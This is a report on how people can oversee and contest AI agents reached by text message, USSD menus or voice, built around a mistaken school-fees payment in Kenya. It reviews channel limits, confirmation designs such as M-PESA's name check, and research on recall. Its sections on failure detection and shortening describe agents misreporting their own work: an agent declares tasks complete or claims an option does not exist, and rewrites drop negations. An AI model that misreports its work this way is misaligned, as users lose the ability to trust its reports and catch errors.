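# Oversight and contestability of AI agents reached only by short text or voice

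## What is a narrow channel, and what does oversight need from it?

A narrow channel is a means of contact that carries only a little text or speech at a time, such as a text message, a menu on a basic phone, a phone call or a speaker without a screen. Banks, phone companies and shops have served customers this way for decades. Some businesses now use these channels to connect customers to an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying or booking, as well as answering questions. Oversight here means what the person using the channel can do about the agent, from finding out what it is doing to getting a mistake corrected. It includes contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision or action, get it reviewed and, if it was wrong, get it corrected.

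Suppose a mother in Kisumu, in western Kenya, texts an agent to pay her daughter's fees of 12,500 shillings at St Mary's Primary. Several schools share that name. The agent picks one in another county, sends the money and texts back, accurately, that the payment succeeded. She learns of the mistake three weeks later, when the right school sends her daughter home. A human clerk could have made the same error, but she could have watched him fill in the form and gone back to his counter afterwards. With the agent, she can check the payment beforehand or contest it afterwards only by short text messages, unless she finds another channel.

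### How much each channel carries

An SMS text message holds up to 140 bytes, according to iTecSpec's *Services and service elements*, a copy of part of the standard. Basic Latin letters take seven bits each, so 160 fit. Most other scripts need sixteen bits per character, which lowers the limit to 70. The standards also define seven-bit tables for some languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but these help only where the phones and the network support them.

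Longer texts are sent as linked parts. Each part uses six octets for a header containing its number and a shared reference, which leaves room for 153 Latin characters, or 67 in a script that needs sixteen bits per character. 3GPP (2023), the body that writes the mobile phone standards, allows up to 255 parts, or 39,015 Latin characters, enough in principle for an agent to send a whole contract. However, the network handles each part as a separate message, and only the receiving phone joins them. Nothing in the network checks that the set is complete, even if the third part of an explanation goes missing. The network receives a report of whether each message reached the phone, but the report does not show that anybody read it.

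A usable request for approval in the mother's case might read: "Pay KES 12,500 to St Mary's Primary, Kisumu, a/c 400221, for Achieng Otieno, term 1? Fee KES 30. Reply YES to pay or NO to stop." That is 128 characters, which leaves 32 in a single text for everything else she might want to know, such as why the agent chose this school, what happens if she does not answer, and where to complain. A message of the same length takes two parts in a script that needs sixteen-bit encoding. The English message also takes two parts if the template contains a curly apostrophe, which the seven-bit alphabet lacks.

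USSD is the technology behind the menus that people open by dialling a code that starts with a star and ends with a hash. All Things Distributed's *What is USSD (and who cares)?* describes how the request goes through a gateway to the application for that code, and a menu comes back by the same path. USSD works on every phone and needs no data plan. A USSD string of 160 octets holds 182 seven-bit characters, by the arithmetic in iTecSpec's *Individual parameters*, or 80 sixteen-bit ones. Not all operators support the full length, so the messaging provider Clickatell's *USSD features* advises customers to stay within 160 characters.

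USSD users get fewer characters for a reply than a menu gets for each screen. *What is the character limit for USSD menus and user input*, a Kenyan help page by Wavinya that is more than five years old, gives limits of 160 characters per screen and 80 per reply on Safaricom, and 184 and 90 on Airtel. These figures are rough guides, since Airtel's screen limit is two characters more than the packing arithmetic allows. Both networks automatically split longer menus into pages, but there is nothing comparable for long replies, so a user may have only 80 characters, half a text message, to explain what went wrong.

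USSD sessions are also limited in time. ETSI's standard *Unstructured Supplementary Service Data (USSD); Stage 2* (2024) allows the network to drop a session when an application's timer expires, and operators choose their own timer values. Africa's Talking's *What is the duration of a USSD session for Kenyan telcos* lists a total session length of 180 seconds on Safaricom, Airtel and Equitel. Within that time, customers have 30 seconds to answer each screen on Safaricom or Equitel and 60 seconds on Airtel. On Airtel, the application must also respond within 15 seconds. An ordinary menu can do this easily, but an AI agent that has to look up a school, check a balance and call a payment service may not, in which case the session closes before the user sees an answer.

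The user keeps no record of a USSD session. The phone displays text and waits for input, and the screens disappear when the session ends. According to ETSI's *Unstructured Supplementary Service Data (USSD); Stage 1* (2024), only the application on the network side links one screen to the next. This matters in later disputes because the company holds the only full record of what the user saw and chose, if one exists at all. Payment services usually send an SMS receipt for payments that went through, but a user whose session fails halfway may not know whether she paid.

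The same standard requires a command that lets the user end a dialogue without answering. This stops the conversation, but not necessarily a payment the user approved two screens earlier. The network can also open a session, so an agent could in principle make an approval request appear on a basic phone. But according to iTecSpec's *Network initiated unstructured supplementary service*, a phone rejects the request if its owner is dialling or already has another USSD session open.

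Interactive voice response (IVR) is a phone system that plays recorded or synthetic speech and takes key presses or spoken replies. It has no character limit, but it is limited by the length of the call and by the caller's memory, since she cannot reread what she heard (the next section covers how much people absorb). Afterwards, her phone shows the call's number, time and duration, but the words are kept only if someone, usually the company, recorded the call.

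A smart speaker without a screen works much like an IVR line without the keypad. It needs an internet connection, and anyone in the room can hear it, talk to it, and overhear a spoken PIN. If a log exists, the owner can generally find it in a phone app.

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp are narrow more because of how people use them than because of any technical standard. They can carry long messages, pictures, voice notes and links, and the thread stays on the phone. But people read messages a few lines at a time on a small screen, between other conversations, and companies write their messages to be read that way. The apps also need internet access, which in practice mostly means a smartphone.

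| Channel | Room per message | What the user keeps | Can the user reply? | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 160 characters, or 70 in sixteen-bit scripts | The message | Yes, unless it came from a sender name that takes no replies | The sender, for each part |
| USSD | About 160 to 182 characters a screen | Nothing | Yes, within seconds | The user or the service, often by session |
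| IVR | A few spoken sentences | An entry in the call log | Yes, during the call | The caller, unless the number is toll-free |
| Messaging app | Long texts, pictures, links | The thread | Yes, at any time | The user for data; the business for some messages |
| Screenless speaker | A few spoken sentences | Perhaps a log in an app | Yes, by voice | The household, for its internet connection |

The last column is a rule of thumb, because operators set the prices and the arrangements differ by country. It still matters for oversight, because a user who pays for each exchange pays for every extra question a careful agent asks and every complaint she makes.

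For oversight, channels differ in how much information they carry, whether they leave a record and whether the user can reply, and a channel that has one of these features may lack another. For example, users can reply immediately over USSD, but it leaves no record, whereas a bank alert from a sender name leaves a lasting record but can't be answered. Services often combine the two, using a USSD menu for the payment and a text for the receipt. If even the combination can't carry enough information, the user needs a second channel, such as a letter, a web page, a shop or a human operator, to carry what the narrow one cannot.

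### What has to get through

Before the agent pays, it has to send the mother an explanation and ask for her confirmation. An explanation is an account of what the agent is about to do, or has done, and why. A confirmation is a step in which she approves or stops a specific action before it takes effect. Confirmation needs only a sentence from the agent and a one-word reply, but she can catch an error this way only if the sentence includes the fact that is wrong. She would have said yes to "Pay KES 12,500 to St Mary's?" because it leaves that fact out.

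She may want to stop an action while it is under way. She has hours to stop a payment the agent has scheduled for tomorrow, but perhaps no time to stop an instant transfer. A stop command can be very short, but she needs an open line to the agent at the right moment, and a USSD session that has closed no longer provides one.

Once the money has gone, it is too late to stop the payment, and the remaining options are reversal and appeal. Reversal means returning a completed payment to its sender. It depends mostly on the payment system and on whether the wrong school has spent the money, and the channel needs to carry a reference number and a request. An appeal is a request for someone with the authority to change the outcome to review it. Either may lead to redress, which means getting the problem fixed or the loss repaid. Redress is possible without reversal, since a provider can compensate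 the mother from its own funds while the wrong school keeps her 12,500 shillings.

An appeal is the most demanding use of the channel because the user has to send detail in the direction where they have the least room. They also need an action record to refer to, which is a stored account of what the user asked, what the agent understood, what it did and when. An ordinary payment receipt covers only what was done and when. In the school case, the agent misunderstood the request, so a receipt alone shows a normal payment to a school called St Mary's. A later section covers whether a signed payment authorisation would settle such a dispute.

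### Decisions about the user and actions for the user

The fees payment is an action for the user, which an agent takes on that person's instruction. A decision about the user is an outcome that an organisation's system imposes on them, such as a refused loan. Both may arrive in the same thread and tone, but they require different things from the thread.

Most writing on contestability concerns decisions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system is contestable only if it can explain itself, the person has grounds for a challenge, the two can interact, and the system can correct whatever the challenge shows to be wrong. The paper's example is a toy lender with three rules: an applicant with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get a loan, and everyone else does not.

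People can contest this decision at three levels. The refused applicant can object to the outcome alone, without needing an explanation. She can object to the reasoning in her case only if she knows that she was refused because of a career break. She can then answer that the break was parental leave. In Leofante and colleagues' example, a bank manager or a regulator objects to the rules as a whole after noticing that the first rule makes no allowance for breaks of any kind.

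The first objection fits in one text. The second requires the system to send a reason and the person to send back evidence, and an employer's letter won't fit in an 80-character USSD reply. The third is hardly suited to a phone menu at all. Leofante and colleagues also complain that current explanation methods are mostly "one-shot", with no chance to ask a follow-up question. A text from a sender name that doesn't accept replies has this defect even if its explanation is good.

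This is partly reversed when an agent acts for the user. In the loan example, the lender has the rules and the data, and the applicant lacks reasons for the decision. In the school fees example, the payment is correct if it matches the mother's instruction, and she knows best which St Mary's she meant. She lacks a way to see how the agent interpreted her instruction, and proof of what she asked.

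The available remedies differ too. When an agent makes a decision about a user, such as refusing her application, she isn't asked to confirm it and has no action in progress to stop, so she must rely almost entirely on explanation and appeal. When an agent acts for a user, she may also be able to confirm, stop or reverse the action. These remedies take fewer characters and, when they work, come before the harm or soon after it.

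Some cases involve both an action by the agent and a decision about the user. If the agent tries to pay the right school and the provider's fraud system blocks the transfer, the agent has acted properly and the provider's system has made a decision about the mother, but she sees only one failed payment. Texting the agent to try again will not help her with the block, and she cannot tell this from a message that reads only "payment failed".

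### Who depends on narrow channels

Good counts of people with basic phones are scarce. All Things Distributed puts mobile internet penetration in sub-Saharan Africa at 27%. *Leveraging AI to Bypass the Smartphone Barrier and Advance Digital Inclusion* (Benamara, 2026) cites estimates that "hundreds of millions" of Africans mostly use basic voice and SMS and have not moved on to the internet. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, calls this the "voice era". Neither All Things Distributed nor Benamara names a source, and neither figure is a count of people with basic phones, so this evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than hundreds of millions. The 73% without mobile internet presumably include small children, people with no phone, and people who own a smartphone but cannot afford data.

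Large amounts of money move through narrow channels. Much of it is mobile money, which is held in an electronic wallet tied to a phone number and can be used on a basic phone without a bank account. All Things Distributed reports that M-Pesa, a mobile money service that began in Kenya, processed over $100 billion in 2024, and that Moniepoint, a Nigerian payments company, handled 5.2 billion transactions worth $150 billion. Both also serve customers through apps and other channels, so these totals overstate what passed through USSD menus.

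Many of these users have help. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *Now you can pay with Whatsapp, thanks to this Nigerian* (2026) cites a 2021 World Bank survey in which one in three of the region's mobile money users needed help from family, friends or a cash agent, the person who takes deposits and pays out cash for a mobile money company. So the person who reads the confirmation and presses the key may not be the owner of the money, and an AI agent reached by text cannot easily tell.

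### Agents that already handle payments

The working service most like the mother's agent is Azza, a Nigerian service inside WhatsApp that AfricaNewsAnalysis profiled in December 2026. The user types a request, speaks it in a voice note or sends a photo of a payment slip. The AI interprets the request, and the user confirms the amount and approves the payment with a PIN. Azza has over 13,800 registered users in eight countries and has processed more than 100,000 transactions. The article describes only a check on the amount, which would not have helped in Kisumu, where the amount was right, though Azza may well show the recipient's name too. Azza needs an internet connection, which in practice means a smartphone.

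Index, from the Nigerian payments company Paystack, lets a customer's own AI assistant buy airtime, pay bills, order food and send money in Nigeria. TechCabal's *Paystack launches AI-powered checkout for Nigerian consumers* calls it experimental, and users still need approval for access. Paystack's *Getting started* lists what a user needs: an email address, an account with Claude, ChatGPT or OpenClaw, and a linked account with Zap, Paystack's payment app. The user reviews the permissions once, on a sign-in screen, and the assistant can then act for her. The listed requirements assume internet access, which rules out most basic phones, and Paystack mentions no way to use Index by SMS or USSD.

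Chat can still be the whole interface. Operator, a company that hosts OpenClaw agents, advertises a set-up in which a business owner describes the desired outcome in a Telegram or Discord message and the agent works out which Paystack actions to run. This set-up needs an internet connection too. The agent must also fill in any details missing from the message, and a sender could easily omit one such as a school's county.

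On 7 September 2026, Mastercard and the chat-commerce company Flowcart announced card payments inside WhatsApp in Kenya. ITWeb Africa's *MasterCard enables in-chat card payments* reports that customers pay through a link, a QR code or a checkout within the chat. Flowcart's platform is "AI-powered", though the report does not specify how much the AI does without a person. The service requires a card and, in practice, a smartphone, so it does not reach Kenyans who pay by USSD.

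The clearest example of an agent that answers customers on behalf of businesses is Meta's Business Agent in India. It too is a smartphone service in practice. Meta launched it there in July 2026, according to India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026), and the payments company Razorpay connected its system to the agent on 17 November. Radar Digital's *Razorpay integrates payments into Meta's AI on WhatsApp* reports that the agent recommends products and generates a payment link, and the customer pays by card, online banking or UPI, India's instant payment system, without leaving WhatsApp.

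The Indian agent works for the merchant, who decides when it is active and can take over the conversation at any time. The report describes no matching control for the customer, though no money moves until she completes the payment herself. This protects her against a payment she never wanted, but helps less if the agent has described the product wrongly.

People can use AI from basic phones, but so far mainly to talk. Benamara describes Ask Viamo Anything, a number that people in Zambia can dial from any phone to hear AI-generated answers, and Miss Baza, an assistant from the operator MTN that takes ordinary voice calls in four languages. Both answer questions, and Benamara mentions no payments through either. On this evidence, texting an AI agent from a basic phone to pay school fees remains hypothetical, but MTN already runs both Miss Baza and one of Africa's largest mobile money services.

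## How much can people take in from a short text or a voice?

A proper explanation of a refused loan, or of why an agent chose one school over another, might take 300 words, which is about 1,800 characters in English, counting spaces. Each part of a linked text message holds 153 Latin characters, so the explanation would take twelve parts (1,800 ÷ 153 = 11.8). Some scripts allow only 67 characters per part, so a translation as long as the English would take 27 parts. If one part in a hundred went missing, about one in four of these 27-part explanations would arrive incomplete.

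Over USSD, the same text fills ten screens of 182 characters, or eleven once each screen has a line such as "1 More" to bring up the next. Safaricom's sessions last 180 seconds, so the user has to read 100 words a minute, and loading the screens takes up some of that time. A practised reader can manage this, but someone who reads slowly or in her second language will probably run out of time and lose every screen she has already read. The explanation takes two minutes when spoken at 150 words a minute.

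### What fits in one text

The payment request drafted earlier for the mother in Kisumu names the school, its town and the account number, and leaves 32 characters free. She might want any of the following sentences added. Each count includes the space before the sentence.

| What she might want to know | A short wording | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Where to complain | Help: 0800 000 000. | 20 |
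| What happens if she does not answer | No reply by 6pm = not paid. | 28 |
| Whether she can get the money back | Cannot be undone once sent. | 28 |
| Which other school it might have been | Other match: St Mary's, Siaya. | 31 |
| Why the agent chose this school | 3 schools match; largest chosen. | 33 |

Only one of these fits, because even the two shortest need 48 characters together. The reason for the choice is one character too long unless its full stop is removed. The text leaves out how the agent found the account number and who would review a complaint.

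For catching the mistake in Kisumu, the town's name is more useful than any of the additions. If the agent had picked a St Mary's in Siaya, the request would have read "Siaya" where she expected "Kisumu", and that would be the only visible sign of the error apart from an account number she is unlikely to know by heart. The most useful addition is the other match, because she would see directly that there is a second St Mary's.

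The basics of a loan refusal also fit in one text: "Loan of KES 20,000 refused. Main reason: 4-month gap in your pay, Mar-Jun. To object, reply WHY or call 0800 000 000." This 117-character message gives the applicant a reason she can dispute. It omits where the lender got her pay record, how much the gap counted, what else counted against her and what would change the answer. Only the lender knows these things, whereas the mother already knows which school she meant. So users usually lose more information they need when a shortened message explains a decision about them than when it describes an action for them.

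### Do people listen to the end?

Kilkari, a service of the Indian government, calls families with recorded advice on pregnancy and infant care. Its average call lasts one minute and 15 seconds, according to *Can we design the next generation of digital health communication programs*. *Assessing exposure to Kilkari* analysed the call records of people who joined in 2018. Of the calls that people picked up, just over 48% ran for at least half of the content and 43% for at least three-quarters. About half of the calls therefore ended before the midpoint, but most of the others continued to at least the three-quarter mark. An explanation that leaves its main point until the second minute could lose half its listeners before they hear it.

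*The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports a more favorable figure from a trial in Madhya Pradesh. An average of 65% of the 2,695 women assigned to receive Kilkari heard at least half of the content of the calls they answered. This figure combines many months of calls for each woman, so it doesn't show which individual calls she cut short. Someone waiting for news of her own loan would presumably listen more closely than someone receiving Kilkari's weekly health advice. However, call records show only that the line stayed open, not whether anyone was listening.

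### What do they remember?

Listeners can remember a few familiar facts. In *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems*, Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009) had 48 people book health appointments by voice. Half were aged 18 to 29 and half 52 to 84. Each person made nine bookings, one with each of nine versions of the system. The versions offered one, two or four options at a time, and either confirmed each choice with a question, repeated it in passing or did neither. A researcher took the place of the speech recogniser, so recognition errors had little effect. After each call, participants spent about five minutes on a questionnaire and were then asked to recall the health professional, day, time and place. The younger group averaged 6.4 points out of 7 and the older group 6.3.

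Neither fewer options nor the checks improved recall. The checks made calls longer, and older users took a median of 22 turns with them, compared with 11 to 12.5 without. The checks also made no difference to how often people booked the wrong professional, which happened in 6% of the younger group's bookings and about 9% of the older group's. These results don't quite prove that repetition is useless, because every version ended by reading out all four facts, so even callers who got no checks heard a summary. Scores were also so close to the maximum that they had little room to improve. People who processed information faster in a separate test remembered more, but working memory span made no clear difference.

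The mother's payment request holds about twice as many facts. It takes about 15 seconds to read aloud and includes a price, a fee and a six-digit account number. Le Bigot, Caroux and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating memory constraints on recall of options in interactive voice response system*, told 27 people to attend to the quality of some phone-menu calls, then asked them to recall the menus, which had three, five or seven options. People recalled less when the message was longer and when a suffix, such as a nonsense word, followed the options. In the longer menus, they remembered the last options better than the first. Putting the school and its town last might therefore help the mother remember them, but the question "Do you want to pay?" has to follow them and may reduce recall as the suffix did.

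Being able to look back at a text seems to help people who read well. In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension to Evaluate Readability Formula*, people answered questions about health information that they had either read or heard. On plain-language summaries from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, readers got 72% right and listeners 69%. On pages from the health site WebMD, readers got 75% right and listeners 55%, yet listeners did not rate the material as significantly harder than readers did. A listener may therefore miss about a quarter of what a reader would catch without finding the material difficult, and so have no reason to ask to hear it again.

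Other evidence favors speech. *The effect of multimedia education on patients' health knowledge*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which people recalled spoken messages more accurately than written ones. Those with low health literacy, meaning difficulty finding and using health information, did better with an animation that had spoken narration. A plausible reason, given in *The Effectiveness of Health Animations in Audiences With Different Health Literacy Levels*, is that such people often have trouble reading. Phone calls have speech but no animation, so the result only partly applies to them.

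Sound also tends to be worse on phone calls than in a laboratory. *Memory Deficits for Health Information Provided Through a Telehealth Video Conferencing System* cites experiments in which background noise or sped-up speech reduced recall. One explanation it discusses is that someone straining to hear may understand each sentence at the time but remember less of it afterwards. If that is right, a caller could understand and approve a payment but be unable to say a week later what she approved.

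A listener also has nothing to point at. Ge, He and colleagues (2026), in *VoCa*, watched six pairs of students talk through 18 discussion tasks beside a digital whiteboard. In 17 of the sessions the students pointed at something already on the board while talking about it, and in 12 they went back to earlier material. The whiteboard was part of the exercise, so they were bound to make some use of it. Still, a caller who wants to query "the second reason you gave" has only her memory of it, and the agent may number the reasons differently.

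Listeners can also interrupt a voice agent by accident. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied videos of people talking with a museum robot and with ChatGPT's voice mode. Such agents treat a silence after any speech as the end of a turn, so a listener who murmurs "uh huh" may stop the explanation and set off a new answer. A two-minute explanation leaves many chances for this to happen. Rudaz and colleagues describe models that handle this better, but commercial products hardly used them in 2025.

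### People who read little or nothing

A text message of any length is too long for someone who cannot read. In Bangalore, Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues asked 58 adults from slum communities to send 400 rupees to a brother or sister in urgent need (*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, 2011). The most literate of them could write their names and read isolated words. Twenty people tried a USSD-style text menu in their own language, Kannada, and none finished, even with an experimenter prompting them. Of the 18 who used a spoken menu, 13 finished, in 5.2 minutes on average. All 20 who used drawings with recorded instructions finished, but they took 13 minutes and needed more than three times as many prompts.

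Among the people who failed with the spoken menu, some did not understand what mobile banking was, and some did not know the Kannada words for banking operations. Others thought the recording was a person and kept telling it, "Can't understand what you are saying, Sir". All seven people who had used a voice menu before succeeded, compared with six of the eleven who had not.

A researcher did the speech recognition in this experiment too, so the spoken menu was better than anything on sale at the time, but it could only play fixed recordings. A current AI agent could notice a user's confusion and rephrase "account summary", which might have helped some of the five who failed. The comparison also slightly favors the drawings, because the people who used them watched a video introduction, while the others heard a spoken one.

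Earlier work cited by Medhi and colleagues found that many people who cannot read words can read digits. In Kisumu, such a user could confirm that the amount, 12,500 shillings, was right but could not tell that the name of the town was wrong.

Even people who read well make mistakes when sending information. Medhi and colleagues also trained 13 literate health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat to report patients' symptoms by phone. They made mistakes in 4.5% of entries by SMS and 4.2% on electronic forms. When they dictated to a live operator, they made one mistake in the whole trial, a rate of about 0.5%. If errors are independent, a complaint with eight details has roughly a 31% chance of containing at least one error by SMS, compared with about 4% through the operator. The tuberculosis programme that was planning to use the forms switched to an operator. This is a strong argument for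 giving users who have to appeal a second channel staffed by a person, at least where labour is as cheap as it was in India.

Studies disagree on whether callers do better by speaking or by pressing keys. Medhi and colleagues cite three studies from 2009. In one, people completed more tasks with keys; in another, they did equally well with both but preferred keys; and in the third, they did much better with speech. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review, reports that farmers phoning for agricultural information were among those who did better with keys. Speech recognition was often poor at the time, so these results may not hold for current systems.

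*FormBharo* (2026) describes a newer attempt, a voice agent that fills in a form during a phone call. Its developers are piloting it with low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in rural Maharashtra to enrol them in a health programme. One model transcribes what the caller says, another step extracts the answers, and fixed rules repair many of the extraction errors. With those rules, small, cheap models could match or beat the leading ones at completing forms. The same design could record complaints from people who cannot type them, although complaints often contain information that a form's designers did not expect.

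### Explanations from an agent at work

An AI agent can also explain itself continuously while it acts. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this with 38 people who played a cooperative cooking game with an AI partner. Some players saw the partner's current task as text, some heard it in speech, and the rest got no explanation. Neither form significantly changed how well the teams played, but speech weakened the players' sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the voice made people expect a real partner, while the software only reacted to each moment.

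Their pilot with eight graduate students may be more useful here. At first the system explained itself at every step of the cooking game, and the students could not keep up. The final version gave explanations only when they mattered for coordination. A school payment is much slower than the game, but a user who gets six progress texts about one payment may also miss the text that names the wrong town.

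*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) favours text for factual precision and voice for keeping trust in line with the system's reliability. Its results come from simulations with no human listeners, so they add little to the evidence from experiments.

### How does a listener learn that the agent has failed?

A user can understand every word of a report and still not know that it is false. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied people for whom this matters a great deal. Eight blind people spent three weeks using OLLA, a program through which an AI agent clicks and types in ordinary desktop software. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at 13.2%. The researchers later ran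 the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

OLLA gave users audio feedback after every action, and again when the model decided that the task was complete. This final signal came from the model that had done the work, so it was not an independent check. When asked to save a file as a PDF, the agent opened the export menu and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. When asked for custom margins in Word, it wrongly reported that no such option existed. On tasks that GPT-5 only partly completed, it carried out 68.3% of the necessary steps on average, so the user would have heard a good deal of plausible progress before anything went wrong.

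Kodandaram and colleagues did not measure how participants discovered failures, or how many they missed. Four annotators decided which commands had succeeded by doing each task themselves to establish the steps it required, then going through the agent's logs and screenshots. A blind user has no such record available. She might notice that the agent never mentioned saving, check the document with her own screen reader, or find out when a colleague asks where the PDF is.

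The participants clearly discovered some failures, because several stopped giving the agent the kinds of task it had repeatedly got wrong. Some also kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents from the start. The success rate therefore covers only the tasks people were willing to give it, and nobody knows how GPT-5 would have done on the payments they didn't.

These users were better placed than someone on a basic phone because their documents were on their own computers, where they could inspect them. If the mother's agent texts her that the school in Kisumu does not accept mobile payments, that is the same sort of report as the one about the margins, but she cannot tell whether it is true without ringing the school.

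### Can software shorten an explanation safely?

An AI service will usually use a language model to cut 300 words down to fit a text, and the model may change the meaning. In *Steering While It Speaks*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) tested this kind of rewriting over four weeks in October and November 2026. He was the only subject and had also built the system. His AI assistant, Alicia, reads him a morning briefing of about five minutes. He could press Higher to make the rest shorter and more general, or Lower to make it longer and more concrete. Before a rewrite could play, automated checks and AI judges compared it with a list of claims and caveats it had to keep.

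Alicia produced 392 rewrites. The checks flagged 86 unsupported additions, 64 lost negations (about one for every six rewrites), 64 missing claims or caveats and 17 lost hedges, sometimes several in the same rewrite. If a payment message loses the word "not", a failed transfer may read as a successful one, and Ouilhet Olmos points out that the rewrite sounds just as fluent without it.

The figures combine the shorter and longer versions, so they do not give an error rate for shortening alone. They also depend on how strict the checks were. In a trial run that held rewrites to the exact wording of the list, none of 14 passed. Ten passed after the rule was relaxed and one attempt at repair was allowed. Rewriting was not the only source of failures, since 37 of the 159 original passages failed the check against their own lists.

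With the checks in place, the rewrites that reached him were mostly sound. He heard 15, and a separate AI reviewer found that all 53 of their claims and caveats had survived. Two of them still put more pressure on the listener than the original had, one by adding an outside authority and the other by stating a tentative inference more firmly. The checks also reduced the number of usable rewrites. Alicia attempted 244 versions, and only 163 were usable after repairs. Of the 15 that he heard, 14 were longer versions, so the study contains only one example of a shortened passage that a person heard and that kept its meaning. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence that checked shortening is safe, though it is good evidence that unchecked rewriting is risky.

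For a payment request, the agent can avoid most of the problem by not summarising. Software can instead copy the amount, the payee and the town from the payment instruction into a fixed sentence. Explaining a refused loan is harder, because the reasons vary by applicant and a stock list may not include the true one.

### A short answer first, and more on request

A service can send its explanation in layers, with a short answer first and more for anyone who asks, rather than cutting it for everyone. The loan text above does this with the word WHY. Most people would then get one message instead of twelve. The Kilkari records support putting the main point early, before people hang up. When Ouilhet Olmos did use his controls, eight of his nine requests were for more detail. Kodandaram and colleagues' participants wanted something similar from their agent. One said, "Sometimes I just need it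 to tell me where I am".

But people may not ask. Ouilhet Olmos changed five of his seven briefings in the first week and only two of the next twelve. According to his notes, sometimes the briefing was fine, sometimes he did not want to break his train of thought, and sometimes he was walking or exercising and could not easily use the buttons. The novelty had also worn off, the app's display had changed after the first week, and he was travelling for most of the last week. One man's habits prove little about anyone else's, but a lender that receives few WHY replies has a similar problem, because it cannot tell whether its customers understood the refusal, gave up, or had no credit left to send a text.

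Commarford, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *A comparison of broad versus deep auditory menu structures*, gave people email tasks on a phone system with either long, shallow menus or short, nested ones. People did better with the shallow menus and liked them more, and the difference was larger for those with low working memory capacity. Splitting the information into small pieces made each step easier to hear but the whole task harder to manage. The parallel with explanations is loose, because a person who texts WHY gets one reply and doesn't have to remember a route through a menu. By SMS, she can also reread the first message while she waits for the second. The finding is more relevant to a phone call or a USSD session, where each layer is gone by the time the next arrives.

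Layers also depend on the user suspecting that something is missing, so they are better suited to decisions about the user. An applicant who is refused has good reason to ask why, and the first text needs only the outcome, the main reason and a way to ask for more. But a request to pay 12,500 shillings to St Mary's looks exactly like what the mother asked for, so she will not text WHY. The first message therefore has to include whatever would reveal the mistake, and she has to read it closely before she answers YES.

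## Does asking users to confirm prevent an agent's mistakes?

Asking a user to confirm prevents a mistake only if the request includes the detail that is wrong, the user notices the error, and she answers in time. Confirmation mostly applies to actions an agent takes for the user. But before deciding on a loan, a lender could also ask the applicant to confirm the facts it will use, such as a four-month gap in her pay.

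### Asking, repeating and waiting for an objection

With explicit confirmation, the agent describes the action and waits for a yes. If the mother in Kisumu never answers, it makes no payment. With implicit confirmation, the agent repeats what it understood as it continues, for example, "St Mary's in Siaya, term 1. How much are the fees?" If she doesn't object in her next reply, the agent treats Siaya as correct. With approval by silence, the agent announces the payment and makes it unless she objects within a set time.

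Implicit confirmation saves a turn and does no harm if the caller can object before anything happens, but this is hard to guarantee on a phone call. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that start preparing an action while the caller is still speaking, and cites tests in which a model committed to the original request before the caller corrected herself. It also notes that stopping the agent's speech and cancelling its action are separate controls, so an agent that stops talking when the caller says "no, Kisumu" may still send the money to Siaya.

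Silence is poor evidence of approval because it has many other causes, such as a flat battery, a closed USSD session or a lost signal. In the two surveys described below, 47% of users in Kenya and 74% in Uganda said that poor network quality had affected their use of financial services in the past year. If the agent requires explicit confirmation instead, a lost reply delays a correct payment. The delay can matter if the fees are due that day, but she can usually still pay the next day.

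In the appointment-booking experiment by Wolters and colleagues, neither explicit questions nor implicit repetition reduced the number of wrong bookings.

### How M-PESA checks the recipient's name

M-PESA has tried both silence and an explicit yes. Until 2015, a customer saw only the recipient's number before she paid and learned the name from the receipt, according to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* (2015). By the time she got through to customer service, the recipient had usually withdrawn the money or passed it on. In October 2015 Safaricom, which runs M-PESA in Kenya, introduced Hakikisha, Swahili for "confirm". As CGAP, a research group on financial services for the poor, describes it, the check worked like this:

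1. The customer entered the payment details and then her PIN.
2. The recipient's name appeared on her screen.
3. She had 15 seconds to send the digit 1 if she wanted to stop the payment.
4. If she did nothing, M-PESA sent the money.

Safaricom's undated help page *Hakikisha* describes a slightly different version, in which the customer had 25 seconds to stop the payment by sending any letter or number. The page warns that pressing cancel, dismiss or close would not stop it, so a customer who saw a stranger's name and pressed Cancel, as most people would, still paid the stranger. Anita Kaunga, an M-PESA product manager, told TechCabal that "the call to action was not very clear" and that many customers didn't know what to do.

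Safaricom later replaced this with a Yes or No prompt, and the payment now waits for a Yes, as TechCabal's *Safaricom's big fix* reports. The steps depend on how the customer reaches M-PESA. Techish's *Safaricom now requires users to reconfirm M-PESA recipient number* (2025) reports that some customers using the menu stored on the SIM card had to type the recipient's number twice. The USSD menu has shown the recipient's name before payment since it opened in 2020 (Itimu, 2020, *New MPESA Short Code Has a Nifty Way To Verify Recipient's Details*). In the smartphone app, the customer checks the recipient, amount and fee on one screen and then enters her PIN, as Safaricom's *M PESA App Manual* shows. This order seems better than the one in 2015, when the name appeared only after she had entered her PIN and probably felt finished.

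Showing a payee's name reduces privacy, because anybody can type in a number to find out who owns it. M-PESA therefore allows five name checks a day, and Keverenge (2025), in *Safaricom says M-PESA's Hakikisha slashed erroneous transaction reversals by 66%*, reports a 48-hour lockout after too many cancellations. If the same limits applied to an AI agent, it could use up a customer's daily checks by looking up several possible payees before it found the right one.

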